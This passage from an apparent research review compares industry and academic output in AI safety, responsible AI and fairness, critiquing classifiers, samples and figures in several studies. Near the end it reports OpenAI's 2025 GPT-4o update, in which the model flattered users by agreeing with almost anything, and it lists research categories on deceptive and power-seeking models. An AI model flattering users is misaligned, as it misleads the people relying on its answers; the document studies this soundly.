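The underlying sources have changed as well. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes an earlier version of the corpus that used six databases, including the commercial Web of Science, which is not among the current five. Jahn warns in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* that a loss of affiliation data in OpenAlex would affect every study that uses that data. It is unclear whether the loss affected the Almanac, but missing affiliations would lower the counts for American institutions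 without lowering the total.

Some of the decline in the American share is probably real, since the number of articles with Chinese authors grew by 365% from 2019 to 2024 and the number with Indian authors by 1,481%. The editions don't contain enough information to separate this growth from the changes in the data.

Changes in affiliation data could also affect companies more than universities. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* explains that matching errors can be especially serious for companies and small institutes, which may have few publications for a program to learn from and whose names are often short, common words. ETO uses its own matching program, but a name such as Meta presents the same difficulty.

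### A count by subject from around 2020

ETO offers free safety labels for individual articles. ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay explains how to combine them with OpenAlex records, so a researcher could use OpenAlex's affiliations to estimate industry's share of safety articles. The labels show only whether an article is about safety, so dividing the articles by subject would require another classifier.

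An earlier CSET study, Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), did divide safety research by subject. It used CSET's Map of Science, which at that time grouped papers into clusters by their citations to one another. Toner and Acharya looked for clusters in which at least half of the papers concerned AI and at least 5% contained a keyword such as "adversarial example" or "inverse reinforcement learning". They found 42 clusters and kept 13 after reading 20 to 30 titles from each. They then checked random samples of papers and dropped the clusters in which less than 40% seemed relevant, leaving eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

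| Subject | Clusters | Papers | Share of papers | Papers probably relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 40% | about 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 33% | about 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 27% | about 2,500–2,900 |

The last column multiplies each cluster's size by the share of sampled papers that Toner and Acharya judged relevant. Reward learning has a range because they give two different estimates for two of its clusters. Each estimate has a margin of error of ten percentage points. Robustness still ranks first after this adjustment, and its lead over reward learning grows.

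Most of the robustness papers dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A few small stickers on a stop sign, for instance, can cause a model to read it as a speed limit sign. One cluster of 4,406 papers was almost entirely about this topic. Toner and Acharya suggest that the topic's prestige may have drawn attention away from related problems.

The two interpretability clusters don't separate explainability from mechanistic interpretability. One covers various methods for understanding machine learning models, and the other covers ways of extracting decision rules from neural networks. Toner and Acharya also considered a language-processing cluster that included some work on how models represent language, which is close to what mechanistic interpretability researchers now study. They left it out because they judged only about 16% of its papers relevant,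 an estimate they called especially tentative.

Reward learning means having a model learn its goal from people instead of giving it a fixed formula to maximise. RLHF is a form of reward learning, but these 4,039 papers were in three clusters that were all about people interacting with robots. In a typical study, a robot watches a person perform a task and tries to copy it. The most-cited work was a 2009 survey of this method. Toner and Acharya were unsure how much of this research belonged in AI safety, since many of the papers aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much RLHF research on language models existed around 2020.

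The study has no category for fairness or privacy, and it divides the papers by country rather than by sector. The United States published the most in all three subjects. The European Union was a close second in interpretability, possibly because researchers expected its 2016 data protection law to require explanations of automated decisions. China published far more on robustness than on interpretability. If most of the companies in a study are American and its universities are from all over the world, some of the apparent difference between industry and academia may come from these national differences.

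Researchers can't update these figures by looking up the same clusters, because CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, before the study came out, and again in December 2025. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the current clusters use the wording of titles and abstracts as well as citations. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* says they don't match the previous clusters one to one, so a researcher who wanted newer figures would have to select and check a new set of clusters.

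## How did industry and academia differ from 2010 to 2022?

The study of responsible AI by Ahmed and colleagues compares the two sectors subject by subject, unlike ETO's data. They released it in May 2024 and revised it in January 2026, keeping most of the results but softening the language. They described industry's engagement in responsible AI as "limited" in 2024 and "comparatively modest" in 2026.

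An analysis of publications from 2010 to 2022 found that companies devoted a smaller share of their AI research to responsible AI than universities did, and that companies concentrated on its technical side. The evidence for the first finding is fairly good. The second depends on 391 company papers and a classifier that may have misclassified some social science as AI research.

### The papers and the classifier

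The industry sample contains 679,919 papers from 1,771 firms with American AI patents, and the academic sample contains 5,265,419 papers from 100 American universities. Both samples cover all subjects, so Ahmed and colleagues first identified the AI papers and then, among those, the ones on responsible AI.

Many of the results cover only the 100 firms with the most AI papers. Microsoft, IBM and Google top the list, which also includes Boeing, Pfizer and Exxon Mobil. It includes DeepMind but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A few entries are not companies in the usual sense, such as Sandia National Laboratories, which belongs to the American government. These results therefore describe big technology and engineering firms of the 2010s much better than they describe frontier labs.

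The main classifier combines scores from two programs. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific articles, scores a paper's abstract. XGBoost, which combines many simple decision rules, scores its title and the name of the journal or conference, so the place of publication can change the result. The abstract score counts for 70% of the total and the XGBoost score for 30%. The classifier labels a paper as responsible AI if the total is above 50%. For example, a paper that scores 40% on its abstract and 90% on its title and venue gets 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 = 55%, so it is labeled responsible AI.

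Ahmed and colleagues trained the classifier on 7,355 papers, of which 930 were examples of responsible AI. About four-fifths of those 930 came from three conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) examined FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that machine learning and mathematical work on fairness dominated. A classifier trained on such papers should recognise fairness research easily but may do worse on subjects that rarely appear at these conferences.

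Ahmed and colleagues checked 500 of the classified papers by hand and found that the classifier was right on 92.4% of them. But when a subject is rare, a program can achieve high accuracy just by rejecting the many irrelevant papers. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, doesn't count those correct rejections. SciBERT's F1 score on test papers was still good, at 0.88 out of 1.

They also repeated the comparison with their keyword list of more than 170 terms from eight experts, and with the language model Gemini, which they gave a few dozen labelled examples. Companies had lower rates of responsible AI research under all three methods, and when they trained the main classifier only on journals, only on conferences or only on FAccT's examples of responsible AI.

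### How much responsible AI research did each sector do?

Of the 1,771 firms, 519 published at least one AI paper, and 34.5% of those published at least one on responsible AI. According to the first version of the paper by Ahmed and colleagues, only 58 of the 519 (11.2%) published five or more responsible AI papers over the 13 years.

The first version also reports that about 90% of firms with AI patents published nothing on responsible AI. Ahmed and colleagues' public summary of December 2024 repeats this figure, but the revision drops it. The figure is correct but misleading, because nearly four-fifths of the firms with nothing on responsible AI, 1,252 in all, had published no AI papers of any kind.

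Even the 34.5% is a poor measure of interest, because most of these firms publish little. The average firm in the sample had fewer than 400 papers on all subjects, while the average university had more than 50,000. Suppose a firm published 20 AI papers, and each had a 2.5% chance of being about responsible AI. The firm would have a 60% chance of publishing none on the subject, even if it were as interested as everyone else.

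A fairer comparison accounts for how many AI papers each organisation publishes. Ahmed and colleagues plotted responsible AI papers against all AI papers for the 100 leading firms and the 100 universities, and fitted a line to each group. The firms' line was flatter, meaning that a typical firm published fewer responsible AI papers than a typical university with the same number of AI papers. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates similar to those of elite universities. Weighting papers by citations per year improved some firms' results but left the overall gap about the same. Some of the gap could reflect differences between countries, since the universities are all American and the firms include Nokia, Huawei and Tencent.

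Conference papers provide a test that does not depend on the classifier. For this test, a paper counted as industry if any author listed a company affiliation. At the three responsible AI conferences, industry's share stayed between roughly 20% and 23% from 2018 to 2022. At ten general AI conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, it rose from 29% to 37%.

These shares are enough for a rough specialisation ratio, if the general conferences stand for AI research as a whole and every paper without a company author counts as academic:

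- 2018: (20 to 23% industry ÷ 77 to 80% academia) ÷ (29% ÷ 71%) = about 0.6 to 0.7
- 2022: (20 to 23% industry ÷ 77 to 80% academia) ÷ (37% ÷ 63%) = about 0.4 to 0.5

By 2022, responsible AI conferences accounted for about half as large a share of industry's papers as of academia's. The ratio fell because companies contributed to a larger share of papers at general conferences, while their share at responsible AI conferences barely changed.

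Other research also points to a rise in industry authorship at general conferences. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that the share of language-processing papers with an industry author peaked at 36% in 2022. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) found that, among 10,772 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR for 2015 to 2019, the share written by companies alone held steady while the share written jointly with universities grew by 3.6 percentage points a year. This suggests that the growth Ahmed and colleagues found may also consist largely of joint papers. However, Ahmed's team found the same contrast with fractional counting, under which industry's share doubled in general AI and stayed about level in responsible AI.

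To check whether companies were presenting their responsible AI research at the ten general conferences instead, Ahmed and colleagues ran their classifier on the papers from those conferences and found 1,311 on responsible AI from 2010 to 2022. Industry's share of these papers had also changed little in recent years. In a wider sample of 36,022 journal and conference papers with responsible AI keywords, roughly 15% or fewer had an industry author in any year, again with little recent change.

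Their comparison of how many firms published at each conference is less useful. They counted 33 firms at FAccT, 28 at AIES and six at EAAMO, compared with more than 250 at every general conference. But the three responsible AI conferences published only 851 papers in total in those five years, while the ten general ones published 63,526, so it was almost inevitable that the responsible AI conferences would have far fewer firms.

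A share of 20% to 23% is low compared with the general conferences, but not necessarily by other standards. When Laufer and colleagues surveyed people involved in FAccT, some respondents worried that the conference was too close to industry. Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, so the survey can't show how common the worry was.

### Which subjects did each sector study?

To compare topics, Ahmed and colleagues kept only the responsible AI papers whose authors all came from the same sector. This left 10,408 papers from universities and 391 from firms. They analysed the abstracts in three main ways.

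The first was clustering. A program scored each word in an abstract, giving high scores to words that were frequent there but rare in other abstracts. It then sorted the abstracts into ten groups with similar scores. The researchers named each group after its most typical words and calculated the percentage of each sector's papers in each group.

Clustering puts each paper in one group, but many papers have more than one subject. The second method, a structural topic model, allows for this by treating each abstract as a mixture of topics, for example 60% privacy and 40% fairness. It also uses the authors' sector to estimate which topics are more common in industry and which in academia.

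For the third method, the researchers counted abstracts that contained certain words. For explainable AI, for example, they looked for words beginning with "explain", "interpret" or "transparen", along with a few related terms.

| Method | More prominent in industry | More prominent in academia | Similar in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Explainable AI, human-AI interaction, algorithmic fairness | Human-centric AI, ethical and moral concerns, equitable AI | Bias, privacy, data governance |
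| Topic model | AI model development, model performance, algorithmic fairness | Ethical and moral concerns, accountability, social implications, equitable AI | Privacy |
| Word count | Explainable AI | Human rights, environment, doing good | Avoiding harm |

The three methods agree fairly well. Industry wrote relatively more about technical problems and academia about ethics, rights and social effects, while privacy mattered to both. The two sectors used the "avoiding harm" words at similar rates. These words include "safety", "security" and "protect", so they come closest to safety in the ordinary sense.

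The academic side of the table may be partly wrong, though. The most typical words of the "equitable AI" cluster are "poverty", "inequality", "income", "economic" and "poor", with "households" and "countries" a little further down. These sound like words from development economics papers. In the topic model, the typical words for "accountability" include "racial", "black" and "police". The university sample covered every department, so the classifier probably included some social science unrelated to AI.

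Firms publish much less social science, so such errors would mostly affect the academic figures. They would overstate universities' interest in social effects and shrink the share of academic papers on explainability and technical fairness, making industry's focus on those subjects look stronger by comparison. They would also exaggerate the gap in overall output, although the conference shares, which don't depend on the classifier, show a gap too.

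The industry sample is also small, at 391 papers. If 20% of them were about explainability, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, so small differences between the sectors mean little. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the analysis with 400 randomly chosen academic papers and got consistent results. The unequal sample sizes therefore probably didn't create the pattern, but this check doesn't make the industry figures more precise.

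A bigger problem is that most company research may be missing from this comparison. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* counts 16,226 language-processing papers with an industry author, of which only 1,574, or about 10%, had no academic co-author. If responsible AI is at all similar, the 391 papers are a small and perhaps unusual part of company research. Company researchers may have written about ethics and social effects mainly with university colleagues, and this comparison would miss those papers.

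Ahmed and colleagues also say that industry's range of subjects narrowed over time, but their appendix suggests the opposite. At the three responsible AI conferences, industry papers covered four topics in 2018 and seven in 2022, while academic papers covered eight and then ten. Neither trend is strong evidence, because 802 of the 851 papers at those conferences had an academic author. That leaves at most 49 papers by companies alone, or about ten a year, and ten papers would usually miss some of ten topics even if their subjects were picked at random.

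Hagendorff and Meding got a different result. They searched papers from NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR for words about social impact, and found them in company papers at least as often as in academic ones. Both results can be true, since a paper about image recognition can mention its social impact without being about responsible AI. But Hagendorff and Meding's result is a reason not to conclude that company researchers ignore social impact.

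### Citations and patents

Companies influenced responsible AI out of proportion to the number of papers they published. Ahmed and colleagues looked at the 50 most-cited papers from the three responsible AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Half had an industry author, compared with about a fifth of all papers at those conferences. Google took part in ten of the 50 and Microsoft in nine.

Färber and Tampakis found the same pattern in AI papers generally, which get significantly more citations when a company takes part. Still, it is hard to dismiss companies' research as being for show if other researchers rely on it this much. Only six of the 25 industry papers were by companies alone, so the comparison of subjects would have excluded the other 19.

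Some of this influence may not have lasted. Ahmed and colleagues noted in their first version that nine of the 25 papers had authors who had since left their employers or been dismissed. They omitted this from the revision.

Ahmed and colleagues also used patents to test whether responsible AI research reached products. American patents cited 88 papers by firms on responsible AI and 7,532 on other AI subjects. For papers by universities, the counts were 396 and 15,236. There were far fewer responsible AI papers to cite. The 396 academic papers are about 2.5% of all the academic AI papers that patents cited, which matches the reference value Ahmed and colleagues use for responsible AI's share of AI research. By that standard, patents did not under-cite academic work on responsible AI.

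They found even fewer citations in AI patents, which cited three responsible AI papers from firms and 17 from universities. But the patent data end in 2018, the first year of their data for the responsible AI conferences, so most of the research was too new to appear. Patent citations also don't measure some practical uses. For instance, IBM released a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness, which developers can use whether or not any patent cites the research behind it.

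### How well does the common description fit?

Algorithmic fairness was more prominent in companies' responsible AI papers than in universities', but companies did less responsible AI research. Academia may well have focused more on fairness across AI research as a whole. For example, if companies gave responsible AI half as large a share of their AI papers as universities did, fairness would have to be more than twice as prominent in companies' responsible AI papers to be more prominent in their AI research overall. Work on the ethical and social side of fairness seems to lean more clearly toward academia, subject to the doubts about the classifier.

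Privacy was a common topic in both sectors' responsible AI papers, so the study gives little support to calling it an academic topic. As with fairness, privacy could still make up a larger share of all AI papers in academia than in industry. The classifier may also have missed much of the technical research on privacy. Its training data includes 167 papers from USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, all labeled as not being responsible AI. Research on how to extract personal data from a model often appears at security conferences, so the classifier may have learned to reject it.

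The study can't show which sector leans toward robustness, since none of its main categories covers the subject. Much robustness research appears at ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, and every training example from those three conferences was negative. Hagendorff and Meding found that companies took up fashionable machine learning subjects about two years before academia on average, and one of their search terms was "adversarial". This is weak evidence about robustness, because the word also appears in "generative adversarial networks", a method for producing images.

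The study seems to confirm that industry is ahead on interpretability, but mostly on explainability. The typical words in its explainable AI cluster include "explanations", "human" and "decision", which suggest explanations for the people who use a system. Ahmed and colleagues think companies favour this work partly because it helps them satisfy regulators and sell products. The word count combines "explain" with "interpret", so it can't separate explainability from mechanistic interpretability. The results therefore suggest that industry leaned toward explainability before 2023, but don't show that it leaned toward mechanistic interpretability.

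The study also has no category for RLHF or scalable oversight. Its papers end in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so the data include almost nothing from the period when companies were selling chatbots to the public and had to control the chatbots' behavior.

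## How do industry and academia differ on the safety of language models?

Two later studies also cover the period after ChatGPT's release. Delaney and colleagues counted the safety papers of three frontier labs, so their study can't show a difference between the sectors. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies with six universities. They found that the companies gave a somewhat larger share of their research to safety, and that the universities did relatively more work on risks in everyday use, such as misinformation and errors in medicine.

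### Eighty papers from three labs

Delaney and colleagues studied which kinds of safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They went through the posts on each company's website by hand and used a program to search arXiv for papers that had a first author from one of the companies and certain safety terms in the title. They then read each title and abstract, and more of the paper if they were unsure, to decide whether it fitted their narrow definition of AI safety.

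Eighty papers qualified. The team gave each paper one label, even if several fit, and used a language model to check its choices.

| Subject | Aim of the research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, even where people struggle to judge the output | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out how a network computes its outputs | 19 | 24% |
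| Robustness | Keep behaviour reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to acquire resources or control | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
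| Unlearning | Make a model worse at dangerous tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple examples of deceptive models and test remedies on them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The first two subjects account for 50 of the 80 papers, which fits the usual picture of industry research. But the human feedback category covers both RLHF and scalable oversight, so the count doesn't show how much of the 39% belongs to each. Scalable oversight here includes experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are.

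According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 papers in the interpretability category. They suggest that the topic's prominence may reflect Anthropic's own history and values more than anything companies have in common.

The 17 in that sentence doesn't match the 19 in the table. The 17 is probably left over from the first version of the study, in which faulty code excluded some arXiv papers. The team corrected this on 25 September 2024. If the correction only added papers, Anthropic wrote between 12 and 14 of the 19.

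Readers complained that the corrected list was still incomplete. One reader who knew the interpretability literature estimated that the list missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on the subject. Most of the missing papers this reader listed had no link on the company's website and none of the search terms in their titles. The team acknowledged the problem but didn't add the papers, because adding them for only one company would have been inconsistent.

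The team also let each company decide what counted as a paper. It included one of Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", a set of informal research notes, because Anthropic called it a paper on its website, while Google DeepMind may have used the word more strictly. Both problems make Anthropic look more dominant in interpretability than it was. Because of the missing papers, the three labs together probably published more on interpretability than the table shows.

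Under the rule about first authors, a paper led by a university student with several Anthropic co-authors counted only if Anthropic linked to it. Because Google DeepMind didn't exist in its current form until April 2023, the study also left out earlier papers from Google Brain, the other large AI group at Google.

The study has no university sample, so even a complete list of the labs' papers could not show that industry focuses more on interpretability than academia does. Mechanistic interpretability made up 24% of these labs' safety papers. That would be nearly five times the universities' share if theirs were 5%, but the same if theirs were also 24%. The small categories have the same problem. One reader guessed that researchers outside the labs might have published more than 90 papers on unlearning in the same period, compared with the two in the table. The labs may have published only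 two because they neglect unlearning or because they publish little overall.

### Five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues studied generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington). They found 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, and used a language model to assign each of those to one of eight categories.

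The first version came out as a working paper in April 2025, and the journal *IEEE Access* published a revised version in 2026. The dates and totals are the same, but Strauss and colleagues now describe the sample more accurately, calling the companies "frontier" companies and referring to both groups as the most influential research institutions.

All six universities are American and prominent in AI. Their researchers often move to the companies and back, as Strauss and colleagues point out. Berkeley also has the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies many of the same risks as the frontier labs. A typical university in Europe or Asia probably has less in common with Anthropic than Berkeley does, so the two sectors could differ more than they do in this study.

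With credit divided among authors, Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the 1,527 corporate papers, or 63%. This figure combines Google and DeepMind, unlike the one in Delaney's study. Microsoft has 369 papers, while Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have 62 to 64 each. An average for "corporate AI" in this study is therefore a poor guide to Anthropic or OpenAI.

In the counts by Strauss and colleagues, the six universities published more than twice as many papers as the five companies. This contradicts their statement that corporations carry out the "vast preponderance" of AI research. Citations give stronger support for corporate influence, since the corporate papers received an average of 78 citations each and the academic papers 22.

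### Which sector gave more of its research to safety?

Strauss and colleagues report that safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' generative AI papers and 16% of the companies'. The universities still published more safety papers in total.

The study's totals for "all generative AI" appear to leave out the safety papers, because the unadjusted counts reach 9,439 only when the safety papers are added. Dividing by those totals would overstate the share of safety papers in both sectors, but it would barely change the comparison between them.

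| Method | Academia | Companies | Specialisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional counting, full totals | 12.2% | 16.7% | 1.4 |
| Fractional counting, totals without safety papers | 13.9% | 20.0% | 1.4 |
| Whole counting, full totals | 11.5% | 15.1% | 1.3 |

The headline total of 1,178 safety papers is similarly odd. It is exactly the sum of the 795 academic and 383 corporate papers, which would be correct only if no paper belonged to both groups. Strauss and colleagues say they found surprisingly little co-authorship between the sectors, but they are unlikely to have found none, so the total probably counts some joint papers twice.

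A more serious problem is that the selection criteria differed. A university paper had to contain a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in its title or abstract. But Strauss and colleagues counted all the research that Anthropic and OpenAI published on their websites as generative AI, including research blog posts, which they did not collect from universities. They excluded only system cards (documents describing a newly released model and its tests), product promotions, and posts that duplicated papers.

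Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did. Anthropic and OpenAI may account for much of this difference, although they contributed only 126 of the 1,527 corporate papers. If half of those 126 papers were about safety, the safety share for the other three companies would be 13.7%. If three-quarters were, it would be 11.5%, slightly below the universities' share.

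### Which safety subjects did the companies study?

Strauss and colleagues present the eight categories in charts rather than a table of counts. Their chart of papers shows a number only where an institution had at least ten papers in a category, after adjusting for authorship. Only 27 of the 88 combinations of institution and category reach ten. The underlying data are public, so other researchers could calculate a specialisation ratio for each category, but the ratios would often be based on small numbers.

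The charts do rank the subjects within corporate research.

| Rank | By number of papers | By citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Testing and evaluation | Testing and evaluation |
| 2 | Alignment | Alignment |
| 3 | Privacy and security | Ethics and bias |
| 4 | Interpretability and transparency | Interpretability and transparency |
| 5 | Ethics and bias | Privacy and security |
| 6 | Post-deployment risks and model traits | Post-deployment risks and model traits |
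| 7 | Policy and governance | Policy and governance |
| 8 | Multi-agent and agentic safety | Multi-agent and agentic safety |

These rankings depend on labels from a language model. Strauss and colleagues report no error rate for the labels, and in different places they name three OpenAI models as the one that did the sorting. Using a different model or different instructions could easily swap neighbouring ranks.

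#### Testing and alignment

Testing and evaluation ranks first among the companies in Strauss and colleagues' study, but safety evaluations made up only 11% of the papers in Delaney and colleagues' study. Delaney and colleagues counted tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies, while Strauss and colleagues also counted general performance benchmarks. A paper on how well a model answers science questions could therefore count as testing in Strauss's study but not in Delaney's.

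Alignment comes second, which fits the large share of human feedback papers in Delaney's study. But the companies lead the universities in both testing and alignment mainly by citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. When Strauss and colleagues counted papers instead, the companies no longer dominated, although Google DeepMind still published more safety papers than any single university.

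Strauss and colleagues found that corporate papers were more likely to be highly cited even after accounting for each paper's safety category in a regression. Corporate papers had up to about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with at most 1–2% for academic papers. The regression treated missing citation counts as zero, but only 43 papers lacked a count.

This lead looks smaller than it was because OpenAI's paper on RLHF is missing from the totals. All of its authors were at OpenAI, so adding it would raise OpenAI's citation total from 17,709 to about 30,700 and the total for all five companies by 11%. The evidence that companies lead on alignment is therefore strong for influence but much weaker for the number of papers.

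#### Ethics and bias

Universities stand out most in ethics and bias, which accounts for a far larger share of their citations than of companies' citations. Strauss and colleagues go further and say that the subject "now only receives attention from academic researchers".

Their own charts don't support "only". Among the companies, ethics and bias ranks fifth of eight topics by number of papers and third by citations. The high citation rank may come from older papers, which have had longer to collect citations, so corporate interest could still have declined. The one-label rule may also hide some of the remaining work. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality or values, and a paper written in those terms could easily be labeled as alignment.

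The search for generative AI papers also affects the comparison by leaving out fairness research on other systems. A paper on racial bias in a credit-scoring model or a face recognition system would normally not mention language models or GPT, so it wouldn't be in the sample. Fairness researchers worked on such systems for years before chatbots existed, and many still do. If most of this work comes from universities, as the earlier data on responsible AI suggest, the study understates how much academia leans toward fairness across AI as a whole. The filter doesn't affect a narrower comparison of fairness research on language models, for which the study is better suited.

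#### Interpretability, privacy and security

Interpretability is the fourth-largest subject in the five companies' papers, but it was the second-largest in Delaney's study of three labs. The rankings differ because Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in the smaller study but only 4% of the corporate papers in the larger one. Industry's reputation for interpretability seems to depend heavily on Anthropic, and the evidence for it is weaker when Microsoft and the rest of Google are included.

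Privacy and security ranks third by number of papers, mostly because of Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues suggest a commercial reason: Google has to offer its models through secure cloud services. Google DeepMind's papers in this category are only weak evidence against calling privacy an academic subject, because the category also covers security, and the company could rank highly in it with very few papers on personal data.

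### Research on systems in use

Strauss and colleagues were most interested in deployment-stage research, which studies how AI systems behave and what harm they do once people are using them. Because their category for such risks missed several relevant papers, they searched all the generative AI papers for keywords in eight areas of risk. They found 217 academic papers (6% of academic output) and 67 corporate papers (4% of corporate output).

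| Area | Academic papers | Corporate papers | Specialisation ratio | Share classed as safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 0.4 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 0.4 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 0.6 | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 2.0 | 55% |
| Behavioural effects | 16 | 6 | 0.9 | 38% |
| Commercial uses | 16 | 5 | 0.7 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 1.1 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.6 | 94% |

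Companies devoted well under half as large a share of their research to medicine as universities did, and the same was true of misinformation. Both gaps are too large for chance to easily explain, even with so few corporate papers. It is unclear whether companies or universities devoted a larger share to behavioural effects, disclosure or copyright.

Accuracy is the only sizeable area where the companies were more specialised than the universities, and it accounts for about a third of the companies' total. Without it, the companies' share falls to 3.0% and the universities' to 5.4%. This is what one would expect if companies were less ready to study the harms a product may do to other people than the faults that make it less useful, but eight keyword searches can't establish a motive.

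Some of the study's figures are inconsistent, though none of the discrepancies reverses a result. The table lists 53 academic papers on medicine, but the text gives 57. The table's rows add up to 220 and 70 papers rather than 217 and 67, perhaps because a few papers match two areas. Strauss and colleagues also write that academia published "3 or 5 times" as many papers as the companies on misinformation and medicine, but their counts show six to seven times as many.

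#### What the keywords catch

The keyword method is a bigger problem. A paper counts toward finance if its title or abstract contains "finance" or "financial", so a paper on using a language model to summarise company reports would qualify even if it had nothing to do with harm. Such papers are common, as the last column of the table shows. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers also counted as safety and reliability research, compared with about 39% across all eight areas.

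The search also misses relevant research. The medical keywords are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so a paper about patients who ask a chatbot for a diagnosis would qualify only if it used one of those terms. No keyword covers bias in general, though Strauss and colleagues describe model bias as a deployment-stage issue. When they used two language models to examine the testing and evaluation papers more closely, about 15–35% dealt substantively with systems in use, with little difference between the sectors. Many of those papers probably contain none of the keywords.

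The true shares of deployment-stage research could therefore be higher or lower than 4% and 6%. The comparison between the sectors is more reliable than either percentage because the same keywords applied to both.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary for general readers by the same team, states that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before release. This wrongly treats the 4% as a share of safety papers.

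If the safety shares in the table apply equally to both sectors, about 32 of the companies' 255 safety papers (12%) and about 82 of the universities' 438 (19%) fall into the eight areas. By this rough correction, the companies still did relatively less of this research than the universities, but they did about three times as much as the summary implies.

### Is the gap dangerous?

Strauss and colleagues believe that tests before release can't show how a model will behave in every product. For example, a bank may build a customer service chatbot by connecting its own software to a developer's model. The chatbot may then lack the filters in the developer's own app, and the bank becomes responsible for adding its own. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely or how well businesses add such filters. Only four papers in their database dealt with moderation and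 filtering.

Some harms from language models have already reached the courts. Families have sued Character.ai, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, claiming that its bots were addictive and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. By early 2025 there were nearly 30 American lawsuits over AI and copyright, and lawyers were in trouble for submitting court papers that contained AI hallucinations. Yet the companies studied published two papers on copyright in more than five years, and no paper in the behavioural group, from industry or academia, was about addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots.

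Universities can't easily make up for this, because the companies hold most of the evidence. A developer can see what users ask, how the model replies and when a safety filter activates. Outside researchers mostly have press reports and a few public collections of chats. Companies also have reasons to keep their records private, since the records could reveal bias or manipulation and be used against them in court.

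Strauss and colleagues therefore propose tiered access. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. Companies that shared data in good faith would get some legal protection, much as banks do when they report suspicious transactions.

The AI Disclosures Project's main example is OpenAI's spring 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. Users soon complained that the model agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI later admitted that its deployment process had no specific tests for sycophancy. The AI Disclosures Project argues that this happens when a company competing for market share studies its models mainly in the laboratory. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, considered the failure an honest technical mistake rather than a result of commercial pressure.

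The incident is weaker evidence for a research gap than it first appears. A 2023 study of sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had already found that people, and models trained to imitate their preferences, sometimes chose a well-written, flattering answer over a correct one. OpenAI also said that it was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made this work part of its deployment process. Some of the relevant research was done in the kind of laboratory setting that the project criticises. OpenAI had not turned the research into a test, and more published papers on deployed systems would not necessarily have led it to do so.

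Both sectors also published little in the eight areas, and the gap between them is small by comparison. If the companies had devoted the same share of their papers to these areas as the universities did, they would have published about 93 papers instead of 67. Commercial incentives can't explain why the universities' share was only 6%. Lack of access to data is a better explanation, which supports the proposal for sharing records more than it supports the criticism of companies' priorities.

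A search for research papers may also miss some of what practitioners write about deployed systems. *Implementing AI Governance* (Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2026) compared academic writing on how organisations govern their use of AI with guidance and other documents published outside academic journals. Academic work tended to emphasise principles and controls before deployment, while the other documents more often covered oversight afterwards. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in the counts from the five companies, but it doesn't contradict them, because guidance on oversight is different from research that measures harm.

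## How did the mix of safety subjects change after 2020?

Research on frontier systems and misalignment grew from under 1% of papers at the main machine learning conferences in 2020 to about 8% in 2026, with most of the growth after 2023. Fairness research also grew, but more slowly. Strauss and colleagues pooled five years of papers, so their study shows little about changes from year to year. No count breaks papers down by sector, subject and year together, so it remains unclear whether universities and companies changed what they study or one sector grew faster than the other.

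### How the tracker sorts papers

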